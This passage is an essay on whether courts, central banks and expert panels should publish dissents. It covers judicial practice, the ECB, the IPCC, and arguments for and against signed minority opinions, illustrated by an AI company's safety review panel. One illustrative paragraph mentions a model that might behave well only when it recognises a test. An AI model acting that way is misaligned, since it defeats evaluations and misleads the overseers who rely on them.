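To explain the rise in dissents, many political scientists point to Harlan Fiske Stone, a former law professor who became Chief Justice in 1941 and tolerated open argument. President Franklin Roosevelt had also appointed seven new justices between 1937 and 1941, and several were strong-minded and had little attachment to the court's old habits. Dissents remained common after Stone died in 1946, so his personal style cannot have sustained the change alone. Perhaps he helped to break the custom of avoiding dissent, and nobody afterwards had enough reason to restore it.

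The private records of Morrison Waite, Chief Justice from 1874 to 1888, are evidence that such a custom existed. The political scientists Lee Epstein, Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth studied them and found that the justices had split in about 40% of their private votes but published dissents in only about 9% of cases. Some may have changed their minds after discussion, and others probably decided that their disagreement wasn't worth printing. Either way, the rise in published dissents in the 1940s exaggerates how much more the justices disagreed, because part of it came from their disclosing more.

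### Other legal systems

The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, in London, hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories. Parliament created it in 1833, and it kept the Privy Council's much older practice of giving a single opinion. Its judges formally advise the monarch, who was supposed to receive a single piece of advice, and an order of 1627 had forbidden members of the Council to reveal how each had voted. Most of the judges also sat in the House of Lords, where they published separate opinions. This suggests that each court's rules influenced whether judges disclosed dissent more than their temperament did.

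A 1966 order allowed dissenting opinions in the Privy Council. Two years later, Lord Pearce dissented in a case about whether detention orders made by the rebel government of Rhodesia had legal force.

Ireland moved towards single opinions, then partly back. In 1940 its president asked the Supreme Court whether a bill on detention without trial was constitutional. The court upheld the bill and disclosed that the decision was by majority. A constitutional amendment in 1941 then required a single opinion in such cases and forbade the court to reveal that any other opinion existed. It applied the same rule to most later challenges to the constitutionality of Irish laws. The amendment's supporters wanted certainty, and feared that people would doubt a law if they knew it had survived by one vote.

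The rule produced some odd judgments, in which the judges could publish separate views on what a statute meant but had to give a single opinion on whether it was constitutional. Voters removed the rule for ordinary cases in a 2013 referendum, but it still applies under Article 26 of the constitution to bills the president refers to the court.

No court can later strike down a law that the Supreme Court upheld in this way, so Ireland conceals disagreement about its most permanent rulings. A dissent would be less useful to later judges, who could not reopen the question, but it might still help people who wanted parliament to repeal the law.

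West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court tried an intermediate form before it adopted signed dissents. In 1966 its judges split four to four over a police search of the magazine *Der Spiegel*, and the tie meant that the court could not find a breach of the constitution. The judgment gave both groups' reasoning without naming the judges on each side, which was close to publishing an unattributed minority view.

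In December 1970 the West German parliament gave judges of the Federal Constitutional Court the right to publish signed separate opinions. The same law limited them to a single twelve-year term, so politicians could no longer refuse to re-elect a judge because of a dissent. Germany's ordinary courts still keep their votes secret.

According to *Judicial Dissent* (2010), a German justice who plans to dissent must say so at the end of the deliberations and has three weeks to write the opinion. The announcement seldom changes the majority's view after a long discussion, and the court rarely reopens the case when the text arrives, though the majority may respond to it in the main judgment. Justices usually dissent over fundamental disagreements, but some also have personal reasons, such as not wanting certain circles to associate them with a ruling. A signed dissent may therefore reflect a judge's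 concern for reputation as well as a serious legal objection, and readers can't always tell the two apart.

The two main European courts made opposite choices about disclosing dissent. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, issues one judgment and does not reveal the vote. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, publishes separate opinions. Article 45 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles its judges to deliver them whenever a judgment is not wholly unanimous.

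The Strasbourg and Luxembourg courts both deliberate in secret. Strasbourg's judges interpret this as protecting their discussions but still publish how they voted, while Luxembourg's judges keep their votes secret too. A group that promises confidential discussion therefore still has to decide whether to disclose its disagreements afterwards.

The Luxembourg court's founders considered allowing dissenting opinions but decided against it. Maurice Lagrange, a French negotiator who drafted the court's first statute, recalled that the Dutch delegation raised the idea late in the talks. The negotiators instead created the post of advocate general, partly to make up for the lack of dissents. An advocate general publishes a signed, non-binding opinion before the judges decide. When the court disagrees, readers can compare the two legal arguments, but they still don't know whether any judge agreed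 with the advocate general.

### The judicial trilemma

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, two American scholars of international courts, proposed an explanation for these differences in 2017. They argued that states designing a court want independence, accountability and transparency, but can fully secure at most two of them. Judges are independent if they can decide cases on the facts and the law. They are accountable if someone outside the court has a formal check on them, mainly through the power to reappoint them. A court is transparent, in Dunoff and Pollack's sense, if outsiders can tell how individual judges voted.

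The conflict arises when a government can see how a judge voted and can end the judge's career on the court. Suppose seven judges rule against a government by four votes to three, and one of the four needs that government's nomination to serve another term. If the court publishes the votes, the government knows whom to punish, and the judge knows this before voting. A court can reduce the danger by concealing the votes or by making reappointment impossible.

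The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, keeps its judges' votes secret. They serve six-year terms that governments can renew, an arrangement that a Belgian negotiator opposed from the start because it left judges dependent on ministers. Secrecy gives the judges some protection, since a government that loses a case cannot be sure how any one of them voted. Some of the judges told Dunoff and Pollack that single judgments also make the court more legitimate and encourage judges to work together.

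Secrecy only partly protects judges, however. If a seven-judge court rules against a government, at least four of the judges must have voted against it. With no other information, the government should put the chance that a particular judge did so at 57% or more. The chance is higher if the judges usually agree, and it is 100% if the government learns that they were unanimous.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg once published its judges' votes while their terms were renewable. In 1997 the Bulgarian judge joined a ruling against Bulgaria, and because it was unanimous, his position was public even without a dissent. The following year Bulgaria's government did not nominate him again. It may have had other reasons, but the case shows why judges might worry that their votes will affect their reappointment.

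European governments responded by changing judges' terms of office and keeping separate opinions. Protocol 14, an amendment to the human rights convention that took effect in 2010, replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms. The Strasbourg court now has visible votes and more independence, but governments can no longer reward or punish judges through reappointment. The table compares these arrangements with those of three other courts.

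| Court | Term | Individual votes | What the trilemma implies it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | Secret | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights, 1998–2010 | Six years, renewable | Published | Some independence |
| European Court of Human Rights, since 2010 | Nine years, not renewable | Published | Accountability through reappointment |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Published | Some independence |
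| German Federal Constitutional Court, since 1970 | Twelve years, not renewable | Signed dissents allowed | Accountability through reappointment |
| US Supreme Court | Life | Published | Accountability through reappointment |

Dunoff and Pollack interviewed 19 current and former judges, as well as court officials, but did not treat them as a representative sample. The interviews are better evidence that judges recognise the danger than that it changes their votes, and Dunoff and Pollack did not claim that every judge in an exposed position gives in. The argument also assumes that judges want another term, which is often true but would not be true of a judge about to retire.

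de Búrca (2017), in *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*, summarises several scholars' replies. Gleider Hernández objected that the theory relied too much on American ideas about judges and wanted to add a fourth value, the collective authority of the institution. This addition changes the analysis. A court whose judges had life tenure might still prefer a single judgment because governments would obey it more readily. Marshall, who had nothing to fear from reappointment, made much the same argument.

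Long terms can also put judges at risk. Guim (2017), in *Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics*, points out that a government may not bother to attack a judge who will soon leave, but may think removing one with life tenure is worth a serious political fight. In Ecuador, which Guim discusses, congress dismissed the Supreme Court's judges in 2004 even though they had no fixed terms. A ban on reappointment protects judges only where governments respect the rest of the law.

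A single term prevents a government from rewarding a judge with reappointment, but the government may still control the next post that judge wants. All seven serving Strasbourg judges whom Dunoff and Pollack interviewed supported the single term, but several said that younger judges would still need jobs at home when it ended.

Secret votes can fail too, because anonymity offers little protection against a government that is prepared to guess how a member voted, or to punish one member for a decision the group made. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which used to hear appeals in trade disputes, gave its members four-year terms that could be renewed once. Any individual opinions in its reports were anonymous. In 2016 the United States still blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, objecting to reports he had worked on and to his conduct at hearings.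 A former member told Dunoff and Pollack that members shared out the questions for hearings, so a question did not always reveal the view of the person asking it.

The trilemma also depends on a narrow meaning of accountability. Jefferson wanted separate opinions because judges had life tenure and he thought only concern for their reputations could still restrain them, so he saw publishing votes as a form of accountability. By that definition, a court with life terms and signed opinions has all three values, though reputation is a weaker check than the power to replace judges. Dunoff and Pollack's narrower claim is still persuasive: publishing individual views is most dangerous for people whose next appointment depends on someone those views may anger.

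### What later courts did with dissents

In Plessy v. Ferguson (1896), the Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to one, a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, argued that the Constitution did not permit the law to rank citizens by race, and predicted that people would come to see the decision as pernicious.

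Because Harlan signed his dissent, readers could also compare it with his other opinions. Three years later he wrote a unanimous opinion that left a Georgia county free to run a high school for white children after closing the one for black children. That opinion makes it harder to treat the dissent as a complete account of his views.

The court rejected racial segregation in state schools in Brown v. Board of Education in 1954, 58 years after Plessy. Harlan's dissent in Plessy had given later lawyers a constitutional argument against segregation and the example of a justice who accepted it. The dissent encouraged Thurgood Marshall, who led the legal campaign against segregation, but it did not cause the change. Decades of lawsuits had prepared the way for Brown, and the court's opinion relied heavily on the importance of education and the harm that segregation did to children, without citing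 the dissent.

Dissents sometimes work faster through legislatures. Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote her 2007 dissent on time limits for unequal pay claims with Congress in mind, and Congress changed the law in 2009. Antonin Scalia dissented alone in 1988 against a law on independent prosecutors, which Congress allowed to expire in 1999. Bumatay uses both cases to argue that a dissent can later become law. But lawyers remember the dissents that won and forget most of the others, so famous examples are weak evidence of how likely any one dissent is to matter.

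The justices in Brown chose a unified judgment. They were divided when they first heard the case in 1952. Earl Warren became Chief Justice the following year and spent months seeking agreement. He wanted a short opinion that ordinary people could read and that did not accuse the South. Stanley Reed, the last holdout, had been preparing to dissent but joined the others, so opponents of the ruling had no dissent to quote.

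The US Supreme Court's unanimity in Brown v. Board of Education (1954) did not prevent resistance to school desegregation. About a hundred members of Congress signed a manifesto against the decision in 1956. The justices had left the hardest practical question, how quickly schools must change, for a later ruling, and some historians think this helped them to agree. In 1955 they told school authorities to proceed "with all deliberate speed". Nine years later, little more than 1% of black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children.

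## The case for speaking with one voice

In 2002, Wim Duisenberg, the first president of the European Central Bank (ECB), argued for a strict form of unified judgment. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, he wanted every member of the Governing Council, which sets interest rates for the euro area, to defend its decisions "as if he had been 100% enthusiastic" about them. There are four main arguments for this position, and each could succeed even if the others fail.

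### One instruction to act on

People use safety judgments to decide what to do, such as whether to reopen a footbridge or keep it closed. Most users can't work out which expert is right, and if the same body gives two answers, some will follow one and some the other. The body should therefore give a single conclusion. Lord Mansfield made much the same argument about merchants and insurers.

Central banks have an extra reason to be clear, because their decisions work partly through what people expect. A commercial bank setting the rate on a ten-year loan has to consider what the ECB will do over the following years. In *Accounts and accountability*, Draghi (2015), then the ECB's president, noted that long-term interest rates fell by about one percentage point between the summer of 2014 and January 2015, before the ECB began its large purchases of government bonds. He credited the fall to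 investors' understanding of how the ECB would respond to weak inflation.

Draghi also recalled that in the ECB's early years commentators called even slight differences between its members a "cacophony", while often praising the Bank of England for the richness of its debates. His comparison makes it harder to defend speaking with one voice as a general rule, since similar disagreements alarmed people in one place and reassured them in another. He accepted that context mattered, and by 2015 he thought the ECB was established enough to let outsiders see its members' differing views. Published votes may also make policy easier to predict, as New Europe's *Democratising the ECB* argues. A lender who learns that a committee kept rates unchanged by five votes to four knows that a change may be near.

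*Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (Hahn, Madsen and Reed, 2022) recommends that scientists communicate a consensus wherever possible and leave out theoretical differences that don't affect the policy question. Two engineers who agree that a pier is sound but disagree about why can report that it is sound. When a disagreement affects the decision, the paper proposes giving policymakers a map of the competing arguments and a poll of researchers across the field.

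The need for one instruction is a good reason to avoid separate opinions, but a dissent doesn't have to create a second instruction. American lower courts follow a Supreme Court ruling even when four justices dissent. So advocates of one voice must also show that people who see a dissent will hesitate or disobey. Most readers of an AI company's risk report receive no instruction, because the company itself decides whether to release the model. The argument applies better to staff who must operate a safeguard, or to a customer who wants to know whether a model can safely run unsupervised.

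### Protection from outside pressure

The EU Court of Justice keeps its judges' votes secret. Other groups may also make better decisions this way if powerful outsiders could punish members for how they voted.

At the ECB, the worry is pressure from national governments. The heads of the euro area's national central banks hold most of the seats on the Governing Council. They have a duty to act for the whole euro area, but a governor from a heavily indebted country who voted for higher interest rates might face anger at home. Draghi (2014), in *Monetary policy communication in turbulent times*, argued that attributing positions to individuals would lead people to interpret them through a national perspective and put members under pressure, "perceived or real". He also thought confidentiality helped members speak frankly and change their minds.

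The ECB began publishing accounts of its monetary policy meetings with the January 2015 meeting. The accounts summarise the main arguments but do not identify who made them or give a vote count. Christian Noyer, a member of the Council, had earlier explained to the European Parliament why the bank was reluctant to publish even an anonymous count. In Central Banking's *No need for more transparency at ECB says Noyer*, he warned that a count might blur the members' collective responsibility and encourage journalists and investors to look for national motives.

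A vote count can reveal how an individual member voted, even without names. Suppose a council of 25 raises interest rates by 13 votes to 12, and speeches have already revealed the positions of 24 members, 12 on each side. Anyone who sees the count can tell that the last member voted for the rise.

The same worry came up in 2024, when the ECB's governors discussed publishing individual interest rate forecasts as unnamed dots on a chart, as the US Federal Reserve does. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB governors fear political pressure over Fed style dot plot* (2024), governors expected politicians to try to identify the dot of their own country's central bank chief. One source suggested clustering the dots to conceal individual views.

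Collective responsibility also makes it easier for the losing side to support the result. Draghi noted that without a voting record, members can stand behind a decision even if they would have preferred another. A governor who had publicly opposed a rate rise would find it harder to defend that rise at home.

Draghi and Noyer described a danger without showing that any member had given in to it. Irish Examiner's *ECB minutes should include members’ votes* reported that Jens Weidmann, then president of Germany's central bank, warned against overestimating the risk of pressure. Publication might even have the opposite effect, because a member who favoured their own country would have to do so in full view of the others. In the theoretical model in *Decision making in the ECB's Governing Council*, publishing minutes does reduce governments' influence. VoxEU's *Should ECB minutes be published?*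 argues instead that attributed minutes and voting records would make central bankers answer more to their national governments. The effect probably depends on whether a member has more reason to fear the government at home or critics in the rest of Europe.

AI company employees differ from the ECB's governors because the party with the most power over a dissenting employee is usually the employer, which already knows about the dissent. Keeping the dissent from the public might protect the employee from investors, politicians or online abuse, but not from a manager.

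### Agreement as evidence

A majority that can outvote a critic does not need to answer the critic's reasons. If everyone must accept the text, one objector can delay it until the others answer the objection or change the wording. Outsiders then have more reason to trust the final text than a tally of first opinions, because it has withstood criticism from people who saw the same evidence. Draghi made a similar claim for the ECB. At its January 2015 meeting, the Council considered buying €50 billion of assets a month and chose €60 billion after discussion.

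Agreement is good evidence only if the group would have struggled to agree on a false conclusion. Suppose an outsider thinks an AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A careful panel would agree to call it safe 90% of the time if it was safe, and 30% of the time if it wasn't. When that panel agrees, the chance that the model is safe rises to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

Suppose the members of another panel dislike conflict so much that they would agree to call the model safe 95% of the time whether it was or not. Their agreement leaves the chance that the model is safe at 50%. A reader who sees only a unanimous report can't tell which kind of panel wrote it. A panel can also reach agreement by cutting whatever its members dispute, as climate scientists did when they left the contribution of melting ice sheets out of their sea-level projection.

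In *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, Beatty and Moore (2010) argue that whether a group's conclusion deserves deference depends on the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that deliberation is better when it includes a minority the others cannot dismiss. They therefore reject unanimity as the test of a scientific group's authority, and argue that insisting on it damages both the group's discussions and its openness.

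They propose a kind of consensus they call "deliberative acceptance", based on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint acceptance, in which people accept a claim as their group's position even though some of them don't believe it. In the earlier example, the reviewer who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% might tell the panel, "You examined my evidence properly. I accept 'very low' as our finding, although my own estimate hasn't changed." The panel could then speak as one. An outsider who knew about that exchange would have better grounds for trusting the finding than if all five reviewers had agreed from the start.

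Beatty and Moore still want groups to tell outsiders accurately how far their members agree and disagree. They support publishing a common conclusion, but not publishing "very low" while concealing the 5% estimate, as the company does.

### How interested parties use doubt

In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product." The tobacco industry paid for studies that questioned the link between smoking and lung cancer. Uncertainty was enough to delay regulation, so the industry didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe. Advocates of one voice fear that a published dissent would create the same kind of doubt without an industry having to pay for it. A lobbyist could quote a respected expert from inside the official body, and most of the public could not judge whether the expert had a good argument. These advocates conclude that the body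 should not publish dissent if the resulting delay would lead to deaths.

*Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) argues that some dissent also damages science itself. Its main example is the "hockey stick" graph, which the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in the late 1990s. The graph showed temperatures in the northern hemisphere rising sharply in the twentieth century. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, who were not climate scientists, attacked it in papers in 2003 and 2005. Biddle and Leuschner judge both papers deeply flawed because the first used an incorrect version of the data and the second threw out a warming pattern as if it were noise.

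The criticisms spread anyway. A US senator used the first paper to oppose a climate bill. In 2005 Congressman Joe Barton sent Mann and other scientists demands for information about their funding, data and past work. Mann had to get legal advice and lost research time. A review by the National Academy of Sciences supported the graph, but Barton still held hearings about it.

Biddle and Leuschner argue that attacks like these slow science because researchers must keep answering the same objections and some become afraid to study certain topics or state strong conclusions. They point to evidence that IPCC reports had underestimated emissions and sea-level rise, and to scientists who admitted softening their claims to avoid attack. They accept that more research is needed to establish how far fear changed the findings.

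They hold that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to knowledge if all of these conditions are met:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The dissenters avoid risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Biddle and Leuschner argue that such dissent is harmful in our society because think tanks and sympathetic media spread it and politicians act on it. They do not think it would be harmful in every possible society. A reply to them, *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, argues that the essential ingredients of harmful dissent are skewed science and effective public dissemination.

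Neither account gives an AI company much reason to hide honest disagreement. A reviewer who follows normal standards does not meet the second condition. A reviewer who thinks the company has underestimated a danger does not meet the third either, because they are putting public safety ahead of the company's costs. The tobacco precedent is more relevant when a panel recommends delaying a model and one member insists that the risk is exaggerated. A company that cited tobacco as a reason to withhold warnings about its own product would be reversing the comparison.

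McIntyre and McKitrick were also outsiders, so a unified judgment from the IPCC could not have kept their papers from the public. In a later article, *Is it appropriate to ‘target’ inappropriate dissent?*, Leuschner recommends revealing manufactured dissent for what it is, which means discussing it openly.

*Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues, 2018), a survey of 3,367 people, suggests that the public overestimates disagreement about climate change. On a scale from 0 to 3, climate scientists rated the disagreement in their field at 1.2 on average, while university students and graduates rated it at 1.7 and 1.6. The students and graduates also thought financial incentives mattered more than the scientists did. We would expect these results if campaigns to spread doubt had worked, but the survey could not show what caused the gap. Astrophysicists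 who study cosmic rays rated the disagreement in their own field at 2.0, higher than any group's rating for climate science. Open disagreement has not made cosmic rays politically controversial, probably because nobody makes money from doubts about them.

### Disagreement in a common text

A group can speak with one voice without sounding certain by including its members' range of views in the text they all accept. In its governing principles, for example, the IPCC (2013) requires its member governments to make their best efforts to reach consensus on a report. If they fail, they must explain their differing views and record them on request. Scientific differences go into the scientific document, as appropriate, while differences about policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting.

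The IPCC's procedures (2013) similarly require the scientists who write the chapters to identify competing views that have significant scientific support and give the arguments for them. The scientists also use standard terms such as "high confidence", which reflect both the strength of the evidence and how far the published research agrees. Governments approve the short summary line by line, but accept the much longer chapters without line-by-line approval. Afterwards the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can check how the authors dealt with an objection.

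*Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025) gives examples of how the IPCC has handled disagreement between governments. The IPCC's 2007 report on cutting emissions stated that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity by 2030 if carbon prices rose high enough, and a footnote records that Austria could not agree. In another footnote, Tuvalu objected to a reference to the "low costs" of forest projects, because a chapter of the same report had found that costs rose significantly after accounting for other uses of the land. These footnotes are close to signed dissents by governments, so the IPCC does not strictly speak with one voice.

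The five reviewers at the AI company could all accept a paragraph like this:

"We judge the risk to be very low. Our individual estimates range from 0.1% to 5%, with a median of 0.2%. The highest estimate reflects the possibility that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, which we cannot yet rule out."

The ECB now does something similar in looser language. In July 2026 its president, Christine Lagarde, announced that the Council had voted unanimously to leave interest rates unchanged. Bentzien (2026) reported in *Lagarde* that she also said some members had wondered whether a rise might make sense. Listeners learned that a rise had some support, but not how many members had considered it or who they were.

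The majority still has a lot of control over how a common text describes the minority. The ECB's accounts use phrases such as "broadly agreed" and "widely shared", and Draghi warned readers not to interpret them as quantities. The IPCC's authors have less freedom. Skea points out that they must record any scientifically valid view they cannot reconcile with the consensus, though they still decide which views are valid.

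Consensus can also be slow. By May 2025 the IPCC had held three plenary sessions without agreeing on a timetable for its next main reports, and at one session it could not agree on the record of the previous one. Long negotiations can produce unclear prose, which defeats the purpose of giving people one instruction. Skea cites a sentence in a 2014 report that described emissions pathways as "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C.

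A government can accept a report without agreeing with it. In 2018 the United States accepted the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming but declared that this did not imply endorsement of its findings.

### What would defeat the position

The dispute is partly about values. Someone who believes the public has a right to know how experts were divided may want dissents published even if this does some harm, and no experiment could refute that belief. But the case for one voice also relies on claims about how people behave, which evidence could disprove.

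| Empirical claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A visible dissent makes people less likely to follow a clear instruction | People follow the instruction equally well when they see the dissent |
| Outsiders change members' decisions when they can see individual votes | Members decide the same way whether or not their votes are public |
| Groups that must agree answer objections | Members drop objections that they still believe |
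| Published dissents make campaigns of doubt more effective | Such campaigns do just as well without them |
| Members keep their disagreements private | Members leak them |

Most of the case depends on the last claim, because a group can't give one instruction or deny its critics a quotation if its members talk to the press. The ECB has a poor record of keeping disagreement private. OMFIF's *How the ECB can improve its communications* (2022) says some Council members leaked that two internal committees had allegedly advised against restarting asset purchases. SAFE, a finance research institute in Frankfurt, thinks such disclosures take an embarrassing form partly because the Council has no formal procedure for publicising disagreement. Some former officials quoted in Central Banking's *Should the ECB disclose governing council members’ votes?* think disclosing votes would reduce leaks, while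 others believe anonymity lets governors speak freely. When a dissent leaks, the public hears the version that suits the leaker, usually without the majority's reply.

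## The case for publishing signed dissents

A signed dissent publishes the minority's reasons alongside the majority's conclusion, so outsiders can read them without a leak. Haixin Dang and the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk want scientific groups to adopt this US Supreme Court practice. Dang is mainly interested in how much readers can learn from a divided group, while Pamuk worries that experts quietly decide on the public's behalf how much risk to accept.

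### What a majority report leaves out

Dang thinks a group that has tried and failed to agree should not publish only the majority's view, because readers couldn't tell whether its supporters relied on the same evidence or on conflicting evidence. A consensus text can conceal just as much, and Dang notes that outsiders have trouble finding out how many IPCC scientists expect climate change to be much worse than the panel's reports suggest.

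She objects to a single text that hides people's different reasons for agreeing, but not to the differences themselves. In an earlier paper, *Do Collaborators in Science Need to Agree?* (2019), she argued that a group can be justified in asserting a claim even if its members disagree about the reasons for it, as long as that disagreement is itself justified.

Dang would have the group publish a minority report alongside the majority report. The majority report would still carry the most weight, and members would write a separate one only if they couldn't settle the disagreement in the main text. She thinks people understand a conclusion better when they see what else the same evidence might support. In the example of the five reviewers, someone who reads only "very low" may not notice that the finding assumes the model behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use. A dissent from the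 reviewer who suspects otherwise would draw attention to that assumption.

Dissents may also improve the majority's own text. Dang quotes Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who found that nothing did more than an impressive dissent to make the author of a majority opinion refine her first draft. A confidential memo could have some of the same effect, since the drafters of a risk report must decide what to do about a colleague's written objection. But they can ignore a memo without anyone outside noticing, whereas readers can see whether they answered an objection published alongside the report.

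### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Pamuk argues in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* that expert advisers can't be both useful and neutral about values. Governments ask them whether the evidence is good enough to act on. No amount of evidence rules out error, so the advisers have to consider which mistake would be worse. The owner of a chemical plant and a family living beside it may demand very different amounts of proof that the plant's emissions are harmless.

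In 2020, a US advisory committee initially recommended giving scarce COVID-19 vaccines to essential workers before older people, because more of those workers belonged to minorities that the pandemic had hit hard. The committee called the resulting difference in deaths "minimal". Critics pointed out that the government's own data implied thousands of extra deaths, and the committee soon gave people over 75 a higher priority. Like "very low" in a risk report, "minimal" combined an estimate of harm with a judgment about how much harm is acceptable.

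Outsiders could challenge that judgment because the committee met in public. Pamuk would still let committees deliberate in private, where members can admit the weaknesses of their own positions, and have them publish only the disagreements that remain. She thinks publishing the vote isn't enough, because it omits the minority's reasons. Experts may also fail to recognise their own value judgments, and a colleague who weighs the risks differently is well placed to point them out.

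Her main example of a misleading consensus comes from 1976, when a small outbreak of swine flu killed a soldier at an army base in New Jersey. Advisers to the Centers for Disease Control first recommended making a vaccine but not yet giving it to anyone. The agency's director wanted mass vaccination, so he telephoned the advisers to ask whether they would oppose vaccinating the whole country within three months. They all went along with it, and President Gerald Ford accepted the plan. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine by the end of the year. No pandemic came, and scientists linked the vaccine to a higher risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nervous system.

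Several advisers later admitted they had thought a pandemic unlikely. The plan may still have been reasonable at the time, since even a small chance of a pandemic might have justified it. But policymakers never heard about those doubts. A dissent could have reminded them of the committee's original advice to make the vaccine and wait. However, advisers who gave in over the telephone might not have written one. Pamuk accepts that permission to dissent achieves little unless a committee contains different views and its members feel able to publish them.

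Pamuk makes a similar argument about masks. In February and March 2020, senior US health officials told the public not to buy them, without mentioning that scientists disagreed about how well they worked. The officials changed their advice in April, but many people didn't accept it. Pamuk thinks a published minority view in favour of masks would have made the reversal easier to accept. That is plausible, but she had no case to compare it with, because she found no expert committee that issued a written dissent during the pandemic. The closest was Independent SAGE, a group of British scientists who formed a rival to the government's advisers and published all their advice. Opposition parties used it to question the government's decisions.

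A minister could choose whichever opinion suited the government. Pamuk replies that a consensus protects the public from bad politicians only if the experts are probably right and have the right values. She finds it odd to be so trusting of scientists and so cynical about politicians. A minister who follows the minority also has to take responsibility for that choice. But she admits that there is little evidence about how politicians behave when advisers publish dissents.

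Zeynep Pamuk's two main proposals are minority opinions and a "science court", according to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024). In *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, Pamuk describes the court as a public hearing where rival experts cross-examine each other and a jury of randomly chosen citizens recommends a policy. Signed dissents would also help such a court by identifying who could argue the other side.

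### The ice missing from the 2007 projection

The IPCC (2007) projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. It assumed that ice would keep flowing from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea at about the rate scientists had recently observed. The IPCC calculated that if the flow sped up in proportion to global warming, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher. It left this increase out of the range because it thought scientists understood the process too poorly to say how likely the increase was.

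*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from more extreme ones. Extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* give the example of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise sea levels by about five metres. New observations had shown that existing models could not explain how such ice was behaving, so scientists had reason to be less certain. Yet the IPCC's 2007 summary gave a narrower range for sea-level rise than its previous report, with a lower upper limit.

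Susan Solomon had co-chaired the IPCC group responsible for the projection. In a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), she and her colleagues objected that several of these criticisms were misleading and pointed out that the summary had mentioned the missing ice in words. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that readers remember numbers in a prominent table and often ignore qualifications. People were already quoting 59 centimetres as the maximum without any caveat.

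*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), which drew on IPCC documents and interviews with people involved, attributes the missing estimate partly to new information and partly to how the IPCC had chosen and organised its writing teams. A majority does not seem to have silenced a minority. According to extracts from the paper reproduced in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012), none of the interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. Other IPCC teams had dealt with similar disagreements by publishing a wide range of estimates, and O'Reilly and her colleagues suggest that the sea-level team could have done so too.

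So the case is better evidence for publishing the spread of expert opinion than for publishing signed dissents. A dissent could still have helped if a few scientists had been willing to defend a higher upper limit, because it would have given readers a second number to remember. But a rule allowing dissent would not have guaranteed that anyone would write one. Hulme notes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that the IPCC's procedures permit formal minority reports on its summaries, but people rarely use them.

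### How majority votes can misrepresent reviewers

A committee can also produce a report that most of its members reject, even if all of them speak candidly. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts and called it the doctrinal paradox. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) gives the example of three judges deciding whether someone is liable for breach of contract. The person is liable only if there was a contract and they broke it. Two judges find that there was a contract, and two find a breach, but only one finds both.

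The same thing can happen with an AI model. Suppose a company counts a model as safe only if its capabilities are limited and its safeguards hold, and asks three reviewers about both premises.

| Reviewer | Are its capabilities limited? | Will its safeguards hold? | Is the model safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

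The company will call the model safe if it takes a vote on each premise and then applies its definition, but if it asks the reviewers directly whether the model is safe, the answer will be no.

A single report that followed the majority on each premise might read, "Our reviewers found that the model's capabilities are limited and that its safeguards will hold. We therefore judge it to be safe." But only reviewer A accepts this conclusion. The report would conceal that B and C both think the model is unsafe, for different reasons. The company might need to strengthen the safeguards to satisfy B and run more capability tests to satisfy C.

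Publishing the vote on each premise would not solve this problem. If two premises each pass by 2 to 1, the same two reviewers could have accepted both, in which case most of the panel would think the model safe, or only one reviewer could have, as here. Adding premises can widen the difference between the vote totals and the reviewers' overall judgments. If the company also required that its monitoring would catch any failure, A might reject that premise while B and C accepted it. All three premises would then pass by 2 to 1, although no reviewer thought the model safe.

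If the reviewers voted only on the conclusion, the company would announce that the model was unsafe but could not give a reason that most reviewers shared, because two of the three trust the safeguards and two of the three think the capabilities are limited.

List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no voting rule can guarantee consistent group judgments while meeting a few modest conditions: it must accept any consistent set of views from each member, count all members equally, and settle every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, recommend that judges first discuss matters such as the seriousness of the consequences, then vote on which method to use.

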